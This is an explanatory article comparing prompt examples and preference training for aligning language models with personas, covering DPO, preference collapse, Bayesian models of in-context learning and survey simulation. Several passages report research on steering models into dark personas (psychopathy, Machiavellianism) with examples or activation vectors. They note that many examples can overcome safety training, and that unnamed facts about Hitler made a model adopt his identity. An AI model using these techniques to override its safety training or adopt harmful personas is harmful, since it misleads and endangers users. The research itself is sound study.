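# Aligning language models with personas: examples in the prompt and preference training compared

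## What it means to align a model with a persona

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word is and adding one. Developers train these models further to make them useful assistants, which tend to answer everyone in much the same way. Aligning a model with a persona means making its answers reflect or suit a particular individual, group or character. The two main methods are in-context steering and preference training. In-context steering adds text to the prompt, mainly examples of the persona's answers or choices, without changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Preference training changes the weights, using records of which responses people preferred.

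Suppose Dana, who doesn't drink, asks an assistant to plan a birthday party for twelve friends. A generic plan has a playlist, a cake, a wine table and a cocktail hour. A plan for her might keep the playlist and cake, replace the cocktail hour with a taco bar and charades, and serve good alcohol-free drinks instead of wine. It doesn't have to mention that she doesn't drink. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studies the effects of personalisation over time, includes a similar example in its instructions to a model. If a user with a master's degree in art history wants a day trip, the model can simply suggest places with good galleries, without mentioning the degree.

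### Three aims under one word

The party plan serves Dana's preferences. A pollster might instead want a model that answers as Dana would. If asked whether the state should raise the tax on alcohol, the model should give her answer. In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish personalisation, where the persona belongs to the user, from role-playing, where it belongs to the model.

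Imitating a person and serving her well can conflict. If Dana wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds, a faithful imitation of her repeats the mistake, while an assistant that serves her well corrects it. Researchers also measure the two differently, scoring imitation by agreement with her recorded answers and service by her satisfaction. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat them as separate lines of research for this reason. They also point out that much work on serving people relies on models that play the users, because feedback from real users is hard to collect at scale. If those models imitate users poorly, they can make tests of how well an assistant serves people unreliable.

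A third aim is to give the assistant itself a character that stays the same whoever is asking. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes how leading labs train for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, partly to make the assistant pleasanter to talk to and partly to help it cope with new situations and with users whose values differ. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from the base model, which has learned only to predict text and can already continue the speech of many characters. On their account, post-training, meaning all later training, refines one of these characters, "the Assistant". Before developers did much post-training, they got a rough version of the same character from the prompt alone. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 prompt containing fourteen earlier conversations in which the Assistant was helpful. Developers can therefore use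 either prompting or training for this aim too. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on post-training, rates prompting as surprisingly effective but unstable, which is the usual argument for training a character into the weights.

### One person or many

The standard term for a model that can be aligned with different personas is *steerably pluralistic*, from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024). A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes if, given a question and any attribute from the set, its response faithfully reflects that attribute. An attribute can be a value, a school of thought, or a group of people who share a culture.

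Steerable pluralism, in which a model answers as a given persona, differs from two other kinds of pluralism. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, imagine asking a population for the best way to reduce income inequality: 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. An Overton-pluralistic model (named after the "Overton window" of acceptable opinion) presents every reasonable answer. A distributionally pluralistic model, sampled many times, gives each answer as often as the population does. A steerable model must be told which persona to answer as, or for, and then gives that persona's answer.

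If the persona is one person, there is usually one recorded answer per question, so accuracy is a sensible score. A group's answers vary, so Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, score group personas by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's percentages and the group's. For example, a model that always answers "minimum wage" correctly predicts the answers of 55% of the population, and no fixed guess does better. But its total variation from the group is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it never gives the answers that the other 45% chose.

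An accurate description of a group may therefore reveal little about any one member. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, a method for steering models with survey answers, start from the finding that demographic personas capture group tendencies but miss individuals. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes risk stereotyping, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that models prompted with a group label do not reproduce the variety within the group. Aligning a model directly with an individual is also difficult, because most people leave too little data to learn from. Many methods for individuals therefore still rely on groups. The usual approach, which Xie and colleagues describe, is borrowed from recommender systems and pools data from people with similar tastes.

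### Steering through the prompt

In-context steering uses a prompt that contains an instruction ("answer as this person would" or "plan for this user"), followed by information about the persona and then the new question. The model computes each word of its reply from all of this text, so the persona information shifts the probabilities for that reply only. The model's weights don't change, so the persona doesn't carry over to a new prompt. Everything has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

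Persona information comes in two forms. A persona description states who the persona is or what it likes, such as "Dana, 34, does not drink." Examples show the persona's behaviour, such as three parties Dana planned, or ten pairs of menus with her choice marked. Each worked example is called a shot, so a prompt with eight is an eight-shot prompt. Shots do not always carry information about a persona, though. The prompts in *Speak vs. Know* (2026) contain an instruction, five examples and the question, but the examples only show the answer format. Only a phrase in the instruction, such as "a typical respondent from Mongolia", steers the model, and the researchers leave it out for the unsteered comparison.

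When a prompt only describes a persona, the model fills in the rest from whatever its training text associates with the label. Meister and colleagues asked 346 people how likely they were to read titles from a list of 235 books, then had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, simulate the answers of Democrats and Republicans. With only the group label in the prompt, the models overestimated Democrats' interest in the books. Simulated Democrats answered "very likely" 25% of the time, against 12% for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, against 33%. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers added five examples to the prompt, which were the most similar questions with the group's true distribution of answers. Across the whole benchmark, adding examples worked better than the label alone for every model except GPT-3.5. The prompts with examples also kept the label,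 so the gain measures only what examples add to a description.

Examples have weaknesses too. A person who didn't drink at three parties might never drink, might have been pregnant that year, or might have friends who all drive. A short description can settle which is true, but only if someone thought to include that fact. Xu and colleagues also point out that each added answer makes the prompt longer, and that the model has to process the whole prompt again for each new question.

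### Preference training

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_w$ and $y_l$, of which somebody marked $y_w$ as better. Training normally starts from a model that has learned to reproduce good responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps that follow.

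To get from choices to something a computer can maximise, researchers assume that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that people choose the higher-scoring response more often the larger the gap. The Bradley-Terry model makes this exact:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

With equal rewards the chance is one half, and a gap of 1 makes it about 73%. A reward model is a second network that developers fit to the pairs so that its scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible. They then train the language model, written $\pi$, to earn high rewards without straying too far from where it began:

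$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the language model could start producing odd text that the reward model overrates.

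This objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, training reduces the loss

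$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

In one of Dana's pairs, the alcohol-free plan is preferred to the cocktail plan, and $\beta = 0.1$. If, midway through training, the log-probability of the preferred plan has risen by 2 relative to the reference model and that of the rejected plan has fallen by 1, the margin inside the brackets is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start. The preferred plan is now over seven times as probable as it was ($e^2 \approx 7.4$), and the rejected one is little more than a third as probable. The factor that scales the pair's gradient is still about 85% of its initial value, so a small $\beta$ lets preference training move the model far from its starting point.

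### What pooling does to a minority

These formulas have no variable for who made each choice. Developers usually pool the pairs of many people, which does no harm when those people agree. Suppose, though, that for some question 60% of them prefer a terse answer and 40% a fuller one. The reward gap that best fits this split satisfies $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.6$, which gives $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. This modest gap accurately reflects a mild majority, but the training objective then divides it by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the best policy favours the terse answer by $1.5^{10}$ to 1, or roughly 58 to 1, so it gives that answer about 98% of the time.

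Slocum and colleagues prove that if a share $p$ of people prefer one of two responses, the optimal model gives that response with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, whether it is trained with DPO or with a separate reward model. They put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, so $p$ is usually raised to a power between 10 and 100. At $\beta = 0.1$, if 80% of people prefer one response and the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimal model gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time.

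*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that without the KL term, even a 51/49 split turns into the majority answer every time, which Xiao, Li and colleagues call preference collapse. The paper also shows that the bias remains even with a perfect reward model, so collecting more pooled pairs cannot remove it. The reference model also affects the result. If it gave the terse answer only one time in ten, the trained model would still give it about 86% of the time under the numbers above. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO's implied rewards are unreliable for responses that the reference model hardly ever produces, which is a problem for a persona with unusual tastes.

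These results describe the optimum, which real training often doesn't reach. Xiao and colleagues reply that stopping early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the target itself is skewed. A better objection is that some disagreement is noise. Raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and Slocum and colleagues accept that much of this is probably random error. If so, favoring the majority corrects errors in the data. But the formula treats random error and real differences in taste the same way.

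Both teams propose altered penalties that bring the model's answers back towards the 60/40 split. This would be a strange remedy for Dana, because a model that is terse 60% of the time, whoever asks, gives people the style they prefer in 52% of cases ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), compared with about 60% for the collapsed model. Restoring the mix helps when the aim is to portray a population, but it serves users slightly worse on average. To satisfy both groups, a model has to know which group the user belongs to.

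### The case for personal preferences

Xie and colleagues address this with a small formal change, writing the reward as $r(x,y,u)$, with the user $u$ as a third input alongside the prompt and the response. The 60% and the 40% then no longer contradict each other, because the same response can have a different reward for each user. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about gene editing. One user wants clinical data and a discussion of off-target effects, while another is better served by a comparison with an eraser that corrects spelling mistakes in a recipe, and an average of the two replies would suit neither.

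Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes the fullest argument for building models this way. Gârbacea argues that pooling preferences optimises for an average user who may not exist. A few thousand people, mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, supply the preferences for a model that billions then use. The share of people who get something they would not have chosen also grows with the number of traits. If preferences on three independent traits each split 60/40, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three, so nearly four in five get at least one trait they would not have chosen.

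Gârbacea answers several objections, with uneven success. The reply to the objection that a model per user would cost too much is solid. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose while the main weights stay fixed, is cheap to store, and one existing system serves thousands of them from a single graphics processor. Gârbacea answers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn by calling for better modelling, which is more a hope than a rebuttal. The claim that minorities gain while nobody else loses holds only when the system has read the user correctly. If it guesses wrong, a majority user loses an answer that the pooled model would have got right. Detailed profiles also help anyone who wants to manipulate the person profiled, a risk Gârbacea concedes is serious. Gârbacea therefore proposes that style, tone and level of detail may vary freely, that value-laden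 topics need safeguards, and that factual accuracy and safety should stay the same for everyone. These limits suit an assistant that serves Dana, but not a model that imitates her, because it has to reproduce her mistakes too.

Gârbacea regards prompting and preference training as complementary. Prompts suit immediate context and need no stored weights for each user, but long histories must be compressed to fit the context window and lose detail. Training takes more resources at the outset and suits lasting preferences. Gârbacea adds that prompts guide surface behaviour but cannot easily reshape a model's underlying reasoning, though she offers no experiment to support this. The two methods can also be combined, since preference training can teach a model to make better use of the examples in its prompt.

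### What to ask of a comparison

Scores from different studies mean little without knowing what information each model had. Persona prompting can mean giving a model 130 of a person's answers or just an age and a postcode. A trained model may therefore beat a prompted one because it has seen more information. Xu and colleagues controlled for this by giving their method and the plain prompt the same survey answers. Their method kept the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fixed and added a small learned signal to its activations. It beat the prompt by 2.6 percentage points on questions from the World Values Survey and roughly tied with it on a second survey.

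Interpreting a result requires a baseline. Xu and colleagues also ran each test with *another* person's answers, which shows how much of the benefit comes from having Dana's answers in particular rather than anyone's. It also helps to know the highest achievable score. In their synthetic food test, the simulated diners chose so noisily that even perfect knowledge of their tastes would score only 66%, so a score of 60% would be close to the best possible. If the measure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's, the choice of opponent and judge can decide the outcome.

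Scale can mean more examples in the prompt, more training pairs, larger models or more personas, and a gain from increasing one may not appear when another is increased. More examples are not always better. When Xu and colleagues let their method choose its own questions, it stopped after 6% of the World Values Survey questionnaire and kept 94% of the gain from a full set of answers, compared with at most 42% for a standard adaptive test.

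Lastly, aligning a model with a persona can fail. The persona can slide into stereotype, as the bookish Democrats did, or fade over a long conversation, which *AI YOU Town* (2026) lists as the main difficulty of role-playing. Sometimes the steering has no effect. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that adding demographic descriptions to the prompts of reward models produced almost no statistically significant change in the opinions those models favoured. A description that works on a chat model may therefore have no effect on the model that grades its answers.

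## How examples in the prompt shift a model's answers to persona questions

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's answers change as more of a persona's answers are added to its prompt. One of the five personas believes that life has no meaning. The prompt is written as a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks the assistant whether it would make a given statement, and the assistant answers yes or no as the persona would. The user then asks about a new statement, and the researchers measure the probability that the model gives to the persona's answer.

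The statements come from an older collection, with 1,000 for each persona. The persona agrees with half of them and rejects the other half, so a model that always said yes would be right only half the time. The other four personas are moral nihilism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Bigelow and colleagues wanted traits that assistants rarely show but could easily act out, which leaves plenty of room for examples to change the answers. They tried 25 prompt lengths, from no examples to 128, with 100 random sets of examples at each length. They did most of the work on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated it on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

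The first few examples in the prompt change the model's answers little. With more examples, the model switches fairly quickly to giving the persona's answers, and the share of answers that match the persona levels off near 100%. Llama 3.1 70B switched after only a few examples.

### Examples as evidence about who is speaking

On Bigelow and colleagues' account, the examples in a prompt are evidence about which of the model's many possible characters is speaking, and the model weighs that evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Write $H$ for the hypothesis that the persona is speaking, $H'$ for any other way of answering, and $E$ for the examples. Then

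$$\log\frac{P(H|E)}{P(H'|E)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(H')} + \log\frac{P(E|H)}{P(E|H')}.$$

The left side is the log posterior odds, which measure how strongly the model leans towards the persona after processing the examples. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which measure the same leaning before the examples and are well below zero for a persona that post-training discouraged. The last term, the evidence, measures how much better the persona accounts for the answers in the prompt than the alternative does.

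Every answer in these prompts fits the persona. If each one counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. But earlier work on long prompts found that each further example improves a model's predictions by less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the $n$-th example add an amount proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The sum of $N$ such contributions is close to a constant times $N^{1-\alpha}$, which gives

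$$\log\frac{P(H|E)}{P(H'|E)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the log prior odds and $\gamma$ sets how informative the examples are. To turn log odds into a probability, one applies $\sigma$, the same S-shaped function that turns reward gaps into choices in the Bradley-Terry model. The persona's answer becomes the more probable one when the log odds reach zero, at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

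Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, so that the evidence is the square root of the number of examples. The table shows the probability of the persona's answer for two personas, with log prior odds of −4 and −8.

| Examples | Evidence | Prior −4 | Prior −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 36 | 6 | 88% | 12% |
| 64 | 8 | 98% | 50% |
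| 100 | 10 | 99.8% | 88% |

When the prior log odds of a persona are −4, or about 55 to 1 against, 16 examples are enough to overcome them. When they are −8, or about 3,000 to 1 against, it takes 64. Doubling the log odds against a persona thus quadruples the number of examples needed. A researcher who stopped at 16 would conclude that examples work well for the first persona and hardly at all for the second, although evidence accumulates at the same rate for both. Post-training makes unwanted personas improbable without removing them, so enough examples can overcome a model's safety training in the same way.

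In the derivation, an answer that contradicts the persona also counts as evidence against it. Dana, for example, might turn down wine at three parties and serve champagne at the fourth. If a quarter of the examples contradicted the persona in this way, the net evidence would halve for any number of examples, and the persona with the −4 prior would need 64 examples instead of 16. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this, because all their examples fitted the persona perfectly, but real people are less consistent.

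In persona tests, nobody knows how much a model's answers should change after each example, so it is hard to tell whether the updating is Bayesian or only appears to be. For coin flips, Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) put sequences of biased coin flips in the prompt and found that models broadly updated as the rule predicts. Most errors came from poor starting assumptions rather than faulty updating. The flips also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias, which suggests that examples can override a description when the two disagree.

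### Adding a vector to the model's internal state

Activation steering can also move a model along the curve. It adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. To build the vector, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the model's activations over questions followed by the persona's answer, then subtracted the average over questions followed by the opposite answer. They multiplied this vector by a chosen strength, $m$, and added it at the single layer where it worked best, which was layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. Like in-context steering, activation steering doesn't change the model's weights.

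The theory behind the method is that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, so that moving further in that direction raises the concept's log odds in a straight line. If so, steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, and the full formula becomes

$$\log\frac{P(H|E)}{P(H'|E)} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $a$ converts the strength of the vector into log odds. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior while examples supply evidence. In the illustration above, a vector that added 2 to the log odds would move the switch from 16 examples to 4 for the first persona and from 64 to 36 for the second. A negative strength would delay the switch. Because the effects of steering and examples add up before $\sigma$ converts them into a probability, a small change in the log odds can flip many of the model's answers near the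 switching point but almost none far from it.

Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern over a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama 3.1 8B, the curve held up to a strength of about 3 for the three "dark" personas and 1.5 for the two nihilist ones. Stronger steering pushed the model's answers towards 50/50, even when the prompt contained many examples. On another small model, Phi-4-mini, the vectors had no clear effect.

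The formula also assumes that the directions for different concepts hardly overlap. This assumption matters little in *Belief Dynamics*, because it treats each persona in isolation, but it can fail. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed how strongly it represented anger. A vector meant to make an assistant answer like Dana could likewise change other traits by accident.

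### How good is the fit?

For each persona and model, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four parameters ($a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$) to the average answers at 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. To test the formula, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths, fitted it to the rest and predicted the answers at the omitted strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five personas. The correlation for the switching point was 0.97. The other two small models gave similar results, except that the switching point was harder to predict in Qwen (0.91). For traits that a model already leans towards, such as an interest in science, the overall correlation fell to 0.87.

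This strongly supports the claim that examples and steering combine by addition, but it is weaker support for the rest of the account. Most of the predictions are for steering strengths between those used in the fit, with the same persona and prompt lengths. They don't show that results with 10 examples can predict the effect of 100, or that numbers fitted to one persona work for another. The probability also stays close to 1 over long stretches of the data, which many S-shaped formulas with four adjustable numbers would fit well. Bayes' rule alone doesn't predict the discount $\alpha$, whose form Bigelow and colleagues took from earlier measurements.

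The curve was fitted to averages over 100 sets of examples, so the model's answers may switch earlier or later with any one prompt. In a prompt about a single person, the choice of examples matters as well as their number.

### Which examples to choose

The same Bayesian reasoning suggests a way to choose. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, one of the earlier methods for picking persona examples, looked for statements that would raise the probability of the persona as much as possible. By Bayes' rule,

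$$p(\text{persona}\,|\,\text{statement}) = \frac{p(\text{statement}\,|\,\text{persona})}{p(\text{statement})}\; p(\text{persona}).$$

The prior on the right is the same for every statement, so the best statement is the one with the largest ratio. Choi and Li estimated the numerator with a copy of the model trained on the persona's statements, and used the original model for the denominator. They scored each statement by its log-probability under the copy minus its log-probability under the original, and put the three highest-scoring statements in the prompt.

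A statement can get the highest score without being probable. If its log-probability is −30 under the original model and −20 under the trained copy, it scores 10. A blander statement might go from −14 to −12 and score only 2, although it is far more probable under both models. For a persona interested in literature, a search based only on probability returned "Books are an important part of my life", which almost anyone might say. PICLe tended to select longer, more specific statements, such as one about the pleasure and occasional deep meaning of reading for hours.

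Choi and Li tested the method on 99 personas from the collection that Bigelow and colleagues later used. Without any examples, Llama 2 7B gave the persona's answer 65.5% of the time. Telling the model the persona's name lowered this to 53.9%, while giving it a one-sentence description that it had written raised it to 74.9%. The table shows the scores with examples. In the middle column, every method could choose examples only from statements that the persona agrees with.

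| How the examples were chosen | 3 examples | 3 examples, agreeing only | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.7% | 91.5% | 87.9% |
| Most similar to the question | 84.6% | 92.4% | 88.9% |
| Likelihood ratio (PICLe) | 88.1% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

PICLe came first in every column, but its lead over random choice shrank from 8.4 points to 1.6 once all the methods used only statements the persona agrees with. Three random statements of this kind also did better than ten random ones that mixed agreement and rejection. Showing only what a persona endorses therefore gave most of the benefit. A likely reason is that a rejection carries less information, since many different people would refuse to say "I treat people coldly".

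PICLe also needs much more data than the three examples it puts in the prompt. The trained copy learned from 700 statements per persona, and using 40% of them, or 280, lowered the score only slightly, to 87.0%. Training took less than a minute, but few people have written even 280 statements about themselves. Anyone who has that many could also put far more than three examples in the prompt.

### Examples as a scoring guide

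In the experiments so far, the examples show how a persona answers. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead describe the persona as a numerical profile and use the examples to teach the model how to score responses against it. They call this method few-shot comparative regression.

The profile gives each attribute a target between 0 and 1. One of the two tests uses six moral values, including care, loyalty and authority. The other, based on the HelpSteer2 dataset, uses qualities of a reply such as helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. For each attribute, the model receives a definition, a scale and five similar cases with scores. It writes a short justification and then scores all the responses side by side. A separate calculation picks the response whose scores are closest to the profile by straight-line distance.

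Suppose Dana likes her plans simple and short, with targets of 0.25 for both complexity and verbosity. Plan A scores 0.5 for complexity and 0.25 for verbosity, so its distance from her profile is 0.25. Plan B scores 0.75 and 1, which puts it about 0.9 away, so the method picks plan A. If her neighbour wants a long and elaborate plan, the scores stay the same and only the distances need recalculating.

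In this arrangement the model doesn't make the final choice, which helps with unusual profiles. When Adams and colleagues described a profile in the prompt and let the model choose directly, it had trouble picking responses that were low on every attribute, because its training favours high-scoring ones. The scoring method did about equally well at both extremes.

The method also benefited more than direct prompting from a larger model. On HelpSteer2, where random guessing would be right half the time, its accuracy rose from 59.0% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 68.4% with a 70-billion-parameter one, while the accuracy of direct prompting rose from 52.0% to 57.2%. But on the moral values, the larger model did almost no better with either method.

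The examples themselves contributed little. Removing them from the scoring prompt lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. When Adams and colleagues added five examples of correct choices to the direct prompt, accuracy fell slightly in three of four comparisons and barely rose in the fourth.

That finding is hard to reconcile with Bigelow and colleagues' curve, according to which examples that fit the target should always help. The difference may lie in how much each example reveals. A persona's agreement that life has no meaning directly reveals the trait. But when a persona prefers one long reply to another, any of six values, alone or in combination, could explain the choice, and five choices are far too few to determine which. Adams and colleagues also used small models for this comparison, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

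### When more examples stop helping

*Belief Dynamics* measures only a one-word answer, yes or no. Writing a whole reply in a persona's manner is a harder test. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind VISTA) introduces the SteerEval benchmark, which sets targets at three levels of specificity. At the broadest level, the model should express something general, such as personal autonomy. The middle level specifies how to express it, for instance by presenting decisions as self-directed. At the finest level, the reply must contain a particular word, such as "self-authored". A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 4 on whether it hits the target, follows the user's instruction and reads well, and a combined score penalises weakness in any of the three.

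For a sample of targets, the researchers raised the number of examples from 0 to 16. On the two broader levels, the first few examples produced most of the gain, and more added little. On the finest level, extra examples usually helped less and sometimes lowered the score.

The main results show the same tendency with just three examples. The examples still helped in most pairings of model and domain, but they lowered the combined score in three of the nine pairings at the finest level, compared with one of nine at the broadest.

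The levelling off is compatible with an S-shaped curve. SteerEval's prompts include both an instruction that identifies the target and examples. At the broadest level, the average combined score across all models and domains is about 1.0 without steering, 2.9 with the instruction alone and 3.1 with the instruction and three examples. The instruction already moves the model most of the way up the curve, so the examples can add little. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, only the examples in the prompt identified the persona.

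The reversals are harder to explain, because in the two-way formula an example that fits the target can only raise the log odds. Xu and colleagues suggest that additional examples bring in incidental features, which the model copies at the expense of the strict requirement. A reply that contains the right word also has a topic, a length and a tone, each of which is evidence for some other pattern. The two-way formula can't represent competition among these patterns because it only compares one persona with everything else. In a prompt about a real person, the model may pick up the topic of the examples, so ten emails from Dana about a kitchen renovation may lead it to write about kitchens.

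SteerEval also shows that activation steering works much worse for specific targets than for broad ones. The paper tested personality targets in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of averaged-difference vector. At the broadest level, such as making a reply more independent in spirit, steering scored 2.58, slightly above the 2.46 for a plain instruction. At the finest level, such as requiring a specific word, steering scored 0.08, against 3.36 for the instruction.

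### Facts that never name the figure

If examples work as evidence about who is speaking, indirect clues should work too. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with harmless biographical facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace in Austria near the German border. They wrote the facts as first-person answers without his name, then asked the model for its name, its parents' names, and where and when it was born. Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler about half the time after 6 facts and almost always after 15, and the rise fitted Bigelow and colleagues' formula well. Its answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, changed after about the same number of facts.

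Other clues had no such effect. Earlier experiments had found that fine-tuning a model on archaic bird names could make it talk like someone from the nineteenth century. When Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 examples from the bird-name data in the prompt, the persona hardly changed, so the effect seems to depend on training. Lists of German cities and Israeli dishes in the prompt also failed to shift the persona. They conclude that the facts must point to a coherent character who is well represented in the model's training text.

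A wider test supports the point about representation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested Llama 3.3 70B again, with the same kind of facts for 15 historical personas. On average, the model took on the right identity in 0% of its answers after 2 facts, 25% after 10 and 50% after 32. It did so in 100% of its answers when given an instruction that named the figure and described the period and manner of speaking.

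The average rises gently, but it combines very different cases. Adoption reached between 80% and 100% for famous figures and stayed at 0% for obscure ones, so an average of 50% doesn't describe a typical persona. Five of the fifteen personas were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, with no individual to identify, which may have lowered the average. In terms of the formula, an obscure figure starts with a very low prior and the facts fit many other people about as well, whereas a name identifies the figure immediately.

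Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal state changed along with its answers. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations. After the prompt gave 32 facts about Darwin or another figure, the probe scored false claims that the figure's contemporaries believed as slightly closer to true than similar claims they would have rejected. But the two scores were close together, and both were in the range for false statements. The "belief" in Bigelow and colleagues' account is therefore best understood as the model's estimate of which character is speaking, which doesn't require it to represent the character's opinions as true.

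Much of this small shift did not depend on whose facts were in the prompt. When the researchers swapped in facts about other people from the set, the gap between the two kinds of claim was still about three-quarters as large. The facts seem to have led Llama to answer as someone from the past more than as Darwin in particular. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, however, only facts about the right person produced a gap.

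Dana is more obscure than any of these figures, so no number of facts about her parties will lead a model to a Dana it already knows. These facts can still make it favour the answers of broader types of people she resembles, such as those who don't drink or who plan everything in advance. A model can also learn a pattern that belongs to no character. In a side experiment, Bigelow and colleagues scrambled the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news. Llama 3.1 8B learned the new labelling from examples in the prompt, but needed substantially more of them than for any of the personas.

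## Survey respondents imitated from their profiles and past answers

Surveys record real people's answers, so they can be used to test how well a model imitates people it has no prior information about. A synthetic respondent is a model prompted to answer a questionnaire as a particular person or type of person, and companies already sell such answers as a cheap alternative to fieldwork. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each copying a real participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries.

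Every prompt listed 31 attributes of the real person. Ten were details such as country, age, education and household income, and the other 21 were the person's ratings of values such as being rich, following rules or caring for nature. The list was followed by one of 15 attitude questions from the same survey, on subjects including trust, immigration, climate change and religion. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each answered all 15 questions for every profile, with a separate prompt for each question. Suchecki and Florès compared each answer with the real person's answer.

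### The typical answer for a profile

Suppose ten people share all 31 of Dana's attributes, and the survey asks how far most people can be trusted, on a scale from 0 to 10. They answer 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. Their average answer is 5. Statisticians call the average among people with a given set of attributes the conditional mean.

A model that answers 5 for all ten people gets the group's average right, but it matches only two of them and shows none of their disagreement. Still, 5 is the best guess for any one person, with an average squared error of 4. Picking one of the ten answers at random would reproduce the spread but double the error to 8. A model that sees only a profile therefore can't both reproduce the group's variety and predict its members as well as possible.

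Few real people share all 31 attributes, so Suchecki and Florès estimated the typical answer with a regression fitted to other participants' answers. The table shows the correlations averaged over the 15 questions.

| Whose answers | Correlation with the typical answer | Correlation with the matched person |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.44 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
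| The regression | – | 0.44 |

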